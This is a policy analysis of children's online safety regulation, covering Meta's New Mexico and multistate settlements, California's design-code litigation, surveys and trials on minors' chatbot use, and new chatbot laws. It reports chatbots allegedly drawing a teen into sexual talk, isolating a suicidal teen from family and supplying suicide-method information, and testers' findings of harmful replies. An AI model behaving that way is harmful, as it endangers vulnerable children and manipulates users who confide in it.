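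New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury first considered whether Meta had broken the state's unfair practices law, and a judge then considered whether its platforms were a public nuisance. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million.

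His order also amounts to a small design code. It limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and includes warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta plans to appeal.

#### A design code by settlement

The Oakland trial ended after a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The payments would average at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

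The design terms are probably more important than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these among the terms for under-18s:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters
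- the option of a feed that is not personalised

Meta must also use age assurance and give an independent auditor wide access to its information. If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum.

That condition serves Meta's commercial interests, but it also makes sense because a teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok instead. In the 2020 experiment, adults who quit Instagram moved all their time to other apps.

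According to the California attorney general, Meta will make the changes within months, so engineering did not delay them. A night block needs little more than a clock and the user's age. Facebook could have built one in 2012 if a legislature had required it.

The Meta settlement may not improve children's wellbeing, and nobody has results yet. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Some critics objected that the states had won terms that would be unconstitutional if a law or court imposed them. The states needed years of documents and a trial to get those terms, so litigation could not have produced an early design code.

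### California's blocked code

In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on the UK's Children's Code. The act applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for intentional violations. The trade association NetChoice challenged it in court before it took effect.

In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act because it probably violated the First Amendment. She wrote that the state "provides no evidence of a harm to children's well-being" from using their data for more than one purpose. Bedoya answered that 25 years of COPPA cases showed such harm, including data breaches and adults who contacted children. His examples are good evidence that careless collection harms children, but most don't separate the harm of reusing data from the harm of collecting it carelessly.

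In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the block on one central duty, which would have required companies to report on the risks their services posed to children and then reduce those risks, including the risk that children would see harmful material. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* argued that this would have made companies censor lawful speech on the state's behalf. The court sent most of the remaining questions back to Freeman. The Supreme Court had just made it harder to strike down a law in all its applications at once.

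Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, this time reasoning that a law about services "likely to be accessed by children" depends on what those services contain. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in March 2026. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), the court found that NetChoice had not shown what range of services the law covered, so it could not win against the whole Act. The court lifted the block on age estimation but kept it on four limits on the use of children's data and on the ban on dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), because their wording was too vague.

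The ruling gave both sides some reason to be pleased. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) also stresses that several of the most consequential provisions remain blocked. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the ruling revived the requirement to give children the most protective privacy settings by default, which may be the most useful part. The firm also warns that the Act could remain unenforceable for some time while the case continues in the lower court.

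An American code in 2012 would have faced at least as much trouble in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. A legislature that acts early has less evidence to offer a court, so the free-speech objection is strongest when a design rule could prevent the most harm. This is less of a problem in the UK, so an early British code is a more realistic alternative than an American one.

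The objection doesn't defeat every design rule. The ACLU noted that, in the Ninth Circuit's view, privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional. In August 2026 another California judge refused to block a separate state law on addictive feeds. He held that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026).

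### Lists of features or general duties

A code written in 2000 would have covered web forms, contests and chat rooms, because those were the products legislators knew about. A list of banned features written that year would have missed push notifications, autoplay and ranked feeds. Even a list from 2012 would have missed Snapchat's streaks, which reward friends for exchanging messages every day.

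Companies can also replace a banned feature with another that has the same effect. If Meta hides likes, a teenager can still compare comment or follower counts. In the model, a replacement that restored half the harm would cut the benefit of the design rule from 4.5 to about 2.3, less than the benefit of the minimum-age rule.

The usual reply is that a law should instead require companies to assess and reduce the risks of whatever they build. The UK has some evidence for this. Parliament ordered the Children's Code four years before ChatGPT appeared, yet in 2023 the ICO could act against Snap over its chatbot, My AI, under the general duty to assess data protection risks, without a new law on chatbots. The result was modest, though. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, but that doesn't show whether children became safer.

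General duties are also hard to enforce where a regulator can't easily see the risk, as the ICO found with feeds. In the United States, courts are more likely to block broad wording. They blocked California's duty to assess and reduce risk on free-speech grounds and its ban on dark patterns as too vague, while its more specific rule on age estimation has survived for now. A duty limited to risks such as contact from strangers or use at night would have a better chance in court, because a company could meet it without judging what anyone says.

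An early rule on contact from strangers would also have remained the most useful as services changed, because the same risk appeared in chat rooms in 1998 and later in Musical.ly's direct messages and Fortnite's voice chat. Legislators in 2000 could have required every service to block unknown adults from contacting children by default. They had the FBI's testimony, and they could have written the rule without foreseeing Instagram.

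Average wellbeing is a poor measure of what such a rule would achieve, so it is better to count unwanted approaches. In Béjar's survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, or 130 in every 1,000. Suppose a default block halves the number of victims among the children it protects, and the table's other values for a design rule apply:

$$130 \times 0.6 \times 0.36 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 10.$$

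About ten fewer children in every 1,000 would face an advance each week. If half of the roughly 13 million Americans aged 13 to 15 use Instagram, that is more than 60,000 children a week. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, since nobody has published a trial of such a block and some offenders would move to other apps. With full compliance, the reduction would be about 27 in every 1,000.

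## Children's use of AI products and the evidence of harm

Most teenagers in Europe and the United States have used an AI chatbot, mainly for schoolwork. A minority use one for companionship or emotional support, and most of the serious allegations of harm, including several deaths, involve long personal conversations of that kind.

### How many children use AI, and for what

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) found that 56% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used AI for at least one activity, rising to 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Of those who had used it, 11% had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", which is about 6% of all children in the age group. Ofcom's summary for the public, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives the 11% as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds, which nearly doubles the figure.

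Other British surveys found much more use because they asked a broader question or worded it differently. Internet Matters, a charity that advises parents, found in *Me, Myself and AI research* that two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) reported that 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI "in some form". That wording may include search summaries and photo filters, which a child might not think of as AI.

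EU Kids Online (2026), an academic network, surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries and found that about two-thirds regularly used AI tools. In the network's Italian data, use rose with age, from 70% at 9 and 10 to 98% at 15 and 16, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU Kids Online*.

The best American figures on younger children come from Common Sense Media, a campaign group that surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the same organisation, reports that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Many had only tried AI, and about a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds used it at least weekly. The Irish Examiner's *Sizable rise in children using AI chatbots* gives a similar figure for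 Ireland, where 26% of 8- to 12-year-olds use chatbots.

Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for company or support range from 5% to 72%. The 5% figure comes from a Common Sense Media survey in the EU, summarised in Lisbon Council's *Youth self report vs parental estimates of AI use* (2026). The 72% figure comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which counted anyone who had ever tried an AI companion. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Three North American studies asked about advice or support. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes one by RAND, a research institute. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* covers Canadian pupils, and The Jed Foundation's *Preliminary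 Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers more than 5,500 American pupils.

| Source | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon Council | Young people, EU | Companionship | 5% |
| Ofcom | Ages 8–17, UK | Someone to talk to, or a friend | 6% |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school pupils, US | Talking to AI for companionship | Over 10% |
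| HealthDay | Ages 12–21, US | Mental health advice | 19% |
| Nelson Voice | Grades 4–12, Ontario | Help with feelings, or relationship advice | 21% |
| Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17, US | Any use of an AI companion, even once | 72% |

The two European surveys that covered companionship found similar rates, 5% and 6%. Asking for advice is more common, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend is doing something quite different from one who regards it as a friend. In a separate report on 9- to 16-year-olds in 17 countries, EU Kids Online (2026) found that only 15% had used AI for advice on health and fitness or to share worries and get support. Gallup's 33% is a poor guide to British or American children because its sample included adults up to 22 and habits varied widely between countries. Almost 40%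 of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the US, Canada and the UK.

Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing fast. RAND found that 13.1% of 12- to 21-year-olds had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in its first survey, in February and March 2025, and 19.2% in its second, that November. Each survey included about 1,000 people, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) found that 63.3% of those who had asked for such advice had not discussed it with anyone. Parents nevertheless tend to overestimate how many young people use AI for companionship. In the EU survey, 20% of parents believed that their child did, four times the share of young people who reported it.

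Children who rely most on chatbots often have the least support elsewhere. Internet Matters found that almost a quarter of vulnerable children who used chatbots did so because they had nobody else to talk to. The charity counted children with special educational needs or a physical or mental health disability as vulnerable. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in which 9% of AI users used it heavily for emotional purposes. These heavy users were more likely to have been bullied or to have experienced violence at home.

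### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the company had designed an addictive product and released it to children without adequate safeguards. She also alleged that its chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations and failed to get him help when he mentioned suicide.

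Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Google said it had not created or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

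Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that he started using ChatGPT for homework, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. According to their complaint, which draws on the chat logs, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

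OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards. The same month, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Most concerned adults, but one concerned the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The Raine case was still awaiting trial in early 2026.

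A chatbot history on the phone of a child who died by suicide is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed to the death. Roughly 6,500 Americans aged 10 to 24 die by suicide each year. If a fifth of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, the same share as in RAND's survey, there would be about 1,300 such cases a year even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The true number would be higher, because distressed people are more likely to ask.

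The logs are much better evidence than the coincidence. If they show what the Raines allege, ChatGPT did things that a counsellor would lose a licence for, and that is a dangerous failure even without a controlled trial. The logs still can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, or how often it has helped someone in the same state. The lawsuits establish fairly well that the products can fail badly with a suicidal child, but not how often they do.

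### Tests by adults posing as children

Testers have reproduced similar failures many times. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, also campaign groups, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots from accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes, and the most common kind was sexual.

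These failure rates come from testers who were looking for failures. If one child in 100 asks ChatGPT for an extreme diet in a given month and it complies half the time, one child in 200 receives the diet. The tests measure only how often ChatGPT complies, and the developer interface that produced the 53% has no way to detect that the user is 13. Campaign groups also decide for themselves what counts as harmful.

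Internet Matters ran a gentler test, using the personas of two invented children to talk to ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI over 17 days. One chatbot blocked a sexual answer one day and gave a graphic description the next. Another removed a reply about restricting food, then told the child that some of the deleted material was not really dangerous. One platform included a character with misogynistic and explicit content among its first recommendations. Two personas are too few to establish a failure rate, but protections can weaken over days of conversation, which tests using single prompts miss. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges.

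The type of product makes a large difference. Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on simulated teenage health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, in a study published in *JAMA Network Open*. General assistants such as ChatGPT responded appropriately about 83% of the time, and companion chatbots about 22%. This is some of the best evidence that companions deserve separate treatment, because both kinds of product were tested on the same scenarios.

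AI toys bring the same problems to younger children. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots. Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access. FoloToy put the bear back on sale within weeks, after what it described as a safety review. A short test of a few toys found a defect that the maker had missed, but there seem to be no studies of how such toys affect the children who own them.

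AI can also harm children who never use it. In the Safer Internet Day survey, 60% of young people were worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them, and some children as young as eight had seen people their age do this to others. Limits on chatbot conversations would not protect children from this.

### Why the surveys can't settle which way causation runs

Young people who use AI for company or support report worse mental health in nearly every survey on the subject. In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, found more loneliness, poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and behaviour among pupils who turned to AI for emotional support. Horváth (2026), in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*, reports that Ontario pupils who had asked a chatbot for support or personal advice were twice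 as likely to have emotional difficulties at a clinical level.

Two different explanations fit the Ontario result. In the first, chatbots have no effect, but distressed pupils are twice as likely to ask one for support. If 200 of 1,000 pupils are already distressed, and 35% of them ask, against 17.5% of the rest, then 210 pupils ask a chatbot for support and 70 of them (33%) are distressed. Among the other 790 pupils, 130 (about 16%) are distressed. Distress is then twice as common among the users, even though chatbots caused none of it.

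Now suppose that pupils turn to chatbots regardless of how they feel and that using one doubles the risk of distress. The survey would again find 70 distressed pupils among the 210 users and 130 among the rest, but the chatbots would have caused about 35 of the 70 cases. No analysis of those four numbers alone can distinguish between the two scenarios. Even a chatbot that helped could look harmful if the children who used it were already distressed enough.

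Researchers usually try to solve this by comparing users with non-users who are alike in other ways. The Ontario gap shrank when the team adjusted for loneliness and other factors, but it didn't disappear, which makes it less likely that loneliness explains the whole gap. But if talking to chatbots makes children lonelier, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the harm they want to measure. And if they leave out something important, such as violence at home, the remaining gap is too large. In a survey covered in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, so the missing factors could easily matter more than the chatbot.

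The Ontario researchers suspect that children who are already struggling turn to chatbots. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that preliminary data suggested children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that it may then make their problems worse. Surveys that follow the same children over time could test whether chatbot use or poor mental health comes first but, as with social media, couldn't rule out a third factor that causes both.

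### Trials, mostly with adults

Random assignment removes these problems, but the trials so far have been short and almost all of the participants were adults.

Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters or other topics. These assignments made fairly little difference to loneliness. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, and news reports often treated this as the main result. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this finding, like a survey correlation, can't establish that heavier use caused either outcome. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

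Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group. They had 183 adults either talk to Replika, a companion app, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed harm or benefit several times larger than the effect of quitting Instagram. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. It measured loneliness soon after the conversation, so the result doesn't rule out companions making people lonelier over a year.

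The largest benefits come from a chatbot built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among users with depression, much more than among those on the waiting list. The team had trained Therabot on therapy-style conversations and monitored its replies, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of Character.AI. Waiting lists also tend to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on them know they are not being treated.

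One experiment did involve children. Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a conversation, one in which the chatbot talked like a friend and one in which it made clear that it was a machine. Most of the children preferred the friendly version, and those who did had more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and peers, on average. A company that tests designs by asking teenagers what they like would therefore tend to choose the one that appeals most to vulnerable children. The experiment did not test whether that design harms them.

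Young people mostly report that chatbots help. In RAND's second survey, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from one found it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warned that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than good advice. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% credited it with stopping them from thinking about suicide. These students were adults who had kept using the app, so the survey probably missed people the app had failed. Still, the figure deserves about as much weight as a survey linking chatbots to loneliness. Teenagers also told Internet Matters that they practised a foreign language with a chatbot when nobody at home spoke it.

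The UK government's chief scientific adviser wrote in *Beyond the headlines* that AI companions can support wellbeing and emotional regulation, and that robust long-term data on children and digital technology are lacking. The trials support a weaker version of the first claim, and only for adults over periods of weeks. There is almost no experimental evidence on whether using a companion for a year helps or harms a 13-year-old.

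### What companies changed before a law required it

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Megan Garcia sued. It added activity reports for parents the following March. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November, but still let under-18s make videos and stories with its characters. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, but it did not require a ban.

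OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, turn off voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day when the account is active. ChatGPT applies stricter settings to users it classifies as minors, and adults misclassified this way can verify their age with a selfie. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

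The AI companies acted faster than social media platforms had. Character.AI excluded minors from its main feature about three years after it opened to the public, while Instagram took nearly 11 years to make new teenage accounts private by default. Judging by the dates, lawsuits and publicity seem to have been a large part of the reason.

It is less clear whether the changes work. Parental controls depend on parents to use them, and few parents used the equivalent on Instagram. In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, bypassed OpenAI's controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account, which any teenager could also do.

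Age prediction is more promising because it is a default protection. According to a 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. A system with that error rate would still catch far more minors than a typed birth date is likely to, but among tens of millions of teenagers, it would leave millions with the adult version. Recognising a child also helps only if the stricter settings work. Running the same long conversations through adult and teenage accounts would be a fair test of this, but no company appears to have published such a comparison.

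Character.AI's ban could also have pushed teenagers to other companion apps. Internet Matters found a milder version of this in interviews with children whose schools had recommended specialised chatbots for learning. Some found the answers less detailed and went back to general chatbots with fewer safeguards. Teenagers who lost a favourite character have a stronger motive to look elsewhere, but nobody seems to have counted how many switched to other apps.

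The ban also created a natural experiment. Users who were 17 years and 11 months old lost their conversations in November 2025, while those a month past 18 kept them. If the company surveyed both groups, or let outside researchers do so, comparing them could show whether teenagers felt better or worse without their companions. This method would work much better here than it did in the study of Australia's ban, provided that enough users near the cut-off took part and had given their true ages.

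### Comparison with social media at the same age

Chatbots have spread among teenagers about as fast as social networks did, and perhaps somewhat faster. The Pew Research Center found that 55% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 had a social network profile in late 2006, three years after MySpace launched, and 73% did in 2009. Four years after ChatGPT launched, 77% of American teenagers had used a chatbot. But having a profile is a stronger commitment than having tried a chatbot once, and only 47% of teenagers used AI weekly.

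Children also seem less attached to chatbots than to social media so far. In the Common Sense Media survey, 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. For YouTube, the figure was 32% among teenagers and 66% among younger children. These averages may hide a small group of very attached users, as the survey of heavy emotional users suggests.

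Conversations with a chatbot are more private than most social media. A friend may notice a teenager's posts about self-harm, or another user may report them, but only the company can see what a teenager types to a companion chatbot. The company's own model also writes the replies, so a dangerous message on Character.AI comes from the company's product, whereas on Instagram it comes from a stranger and Meta's fault is failing to stop it. A chatbot company therefore has more control over the harm than a social media platform has over its users, though it can't predict everything its model will write.

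AI companions also have weaker network effects than social media. A teenager who gives up a chatbot may miss it badly but, unlike one who leaves Snapchat, doesn't lose touch with friends. A trial that takes companions away from randomly chosen individual teenagers should therefore measure most of the effect, without assigning whole year groups as the Bradford trial does.

Chatbot logs could make harm easier to study than it was on social media. They record both sides of the conversation word for word, so researchers could check whether a child's mood worsens over weeks and how the chatbot responds. OpenAI has already used software to search conversations for signs of distress. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It didn't publish a separate figure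 for minors.

OpenAI chose what to count and what to release, and outsiders can't check its figures. Opening the chat logs to researchers would put children's privacy at risk, because the logs contain very private things that children have written. Researchers could reduce that risk by running their analysis on the company's systems and taking away only totals, as OpenAI and MIT did in a 2025 study that used software to classify millions of ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. The logs also don't show whether a child slept, told a parent or went to hospital after closing the app. To learn that, researchers would have to link the logs to surveys or health records, with the family's consent.

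## The new rules for chatbots and which earlier rules they resemble

Legislators are regulating chatbots without waiting for better evidence. By early 2026, they had introduced 98 chatbot bills in 34 American states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. By September, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York, one of the twelve, added a much stricter law in October. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

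| Rule | Main duty towards minors | How a company identifies a minor | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, break reminders, no sexually explicit content | It must know the user's age | Private lawsuits | January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Protective defaults, risk assessments, audits | Signal from the device, an age check, or the same protections for everyone | Up to $15,000 per child; lawsuits by harmed children | Age rules January 2027; most duties July 2027 |
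| New York's 2026 law | No "unsafe" companion features | Several age assurance methods | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Ten other US states | Mostly disclosure and limits on sexual or manipulative content | Usually "knows or has reason to know" | Varies | Hawaii 2026, the rest 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | No AI companions | Age verification | Includes criminal penalties | Not law |
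| COPPA, as amended | Parental consent for under-13s' data | Service aimed at children, or actual knowledge | FTC and states | April 2026 |
| Australian industry codes | No sexual, self-harm or similar material | Age assurance | Up to A$49.5 million at the start | March 2026 |
| UK plans | No sexualised chatbots; compulsory breaks | Age checks | Probably Ofcom | Regulations due by July 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No exploiting of children's vulnerability; disclosure | No age check required | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | February 2025 and August 2026 |

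### Reminders and breaks

SB 243 is the older of California's two laws. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the child that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. All twelve states require some form of disclosure.

Disclosure is easy to provide, but it is probably the duty least likely to help. Most teenagers who talk to an AI companion presumably know that it is software. A notice resembles the prompt to reflect in the Danish experiment, where a short wait reduced teenagers' use of social media apps but the prompt did not. A reminder every three hours would also miss a child who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night. Washington will require hourly notices for minors, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*.

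The UK's planned breaks are closer to the wait. The government said in *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) that chatbots would have to introduce mandatory breaks for under-18s. It will consult experts on how long and how frequent these should be. If a break stops the conversation, the Danish results give some reason to expect that children would use chatbots less, but they don't show whether children would feel better.

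### California's second attempt at a design code

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported the law. Like the UK's Children's Code, it lets companies either establish users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children.

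The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change the protective default settings, and they stay on if no parent has linked an account. This is stricter than the Children's Code, which lets children change their own settings. It also avoids the main weakness of parental controls, because a child whose parents do nothing gets the most protection. Ofcom's research suggests that people rarely change defaults. On a mock social media platform, 95% of participants, including children aged 13 to 15, still had the protective settings on at the end. However, a teenager on a real app has more reason to switch them off.

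Other states rely more on parents. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require tools that let parents manage the accounts of children under 13, and of teenagers where the risks justify it, while Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require them for everyone under 18, according to Inside Privacy's *State and federal developments in minors privacy in 2026* (2026). Few parents used such tools on Instagram or Snapchat.

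California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT can switch to a rival company's chatbot. The law also deletes SB 243's special protections for minors on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California companies will apparently have a duty to find out which users are children but almost no chatbot-specific duty to treat them differently.

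#### The age typed into the phone

Adam's Law closes the loophole that let general-audience services avoid COPPA by not knowing users' ages. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a separate California law requires a phone's operating system to ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) to each app that requests it. A chatbot company must request this bracket, and once it receives it, the company is legally treated as knowing the user's age range.

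The signal is only as accurate as the age someone typed into the phone, which nobody has to verify. This is still better than asking a ten-year-old for a birth date in every app, since parents often set up young children's devices. But about a quarter of the American parents surveyed in 2011 had helped a child get around Facebook's age limit. If a parent enters an adult's age on a child's phone, or hands down an old phone without changing the account, every app will treat the child as an adult.

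A company needs a better check when it has no usable age signal, for example when a child opens a chatbot in a web browser. California's proposed regulations accept face analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's stated age. The state will therefore have stricter age checks for websites than for apps, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Banned conversations

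Stricter content rules are more reasonable for chatbots than for social media, because the company's own product writes the messages. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 things, including simulated romance, excessive flattery, claims that the chatbot is conscious, and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety problem.

New York's new law bans a dozen categories of chatbot behaviour with children, including claims to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement of secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must use several methods to check ages, at least one of which doesn't need a government identity document, and delete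 the age data afterwards.

The difference between requiring "reasonable measures" and imposing an outright ban is large for software that writes each reply afresh. Suppose a million teenagers each receive 20 replies a day from a chatbot that breaks a rule once in 10,000 replies. That is 2,000 violations a day, and if a court counted each one separately, New York's maximum penalty would come to $50 million a day. An attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, but a company can't tell in advance what error rate the state will tolerate. California's wording is easier to satisfy, but it also leaves more room for companies to comply without making children much safer.

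Australia's codes, which the industry drafted and eSafety registered in 2025, apply to chatbots that can produce sexual, violent or self-harm material. They require age assurance before a user can reach such material. They closely resemble the UK's children's safety duties. They do less about a companion chatbot that is never explicit but encourages a lonely 13-year-old to talk to it all evening.

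Most of the chatbots that British children use already come under the Online Safety Act, but one that neither works as a search engine nor lets users share material can fall outside it. The government has taken powers to make the providers of all chatbots act on illegal content. That may not be enough, because advice that encourages an eating disorder can harm a child without being illegal.

The EU has no law specifically on children and chatbots. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The ban carries larger fines, but a regulator would have to show that a product distorted children's behaviour and was reasonably likely to harm them, which is difficult with current evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors,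 but it covers services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description well.

### Minimum ages

The *GUARD Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley, would bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer a chatbot that draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or coerces them into suicide. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0, according to Roll Call.

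Connecticut's law may have a similar result. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any general chatbot can produce a wide range of responses, so a cautious company could exclude minors. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar test because he feared it would amount to a ban.

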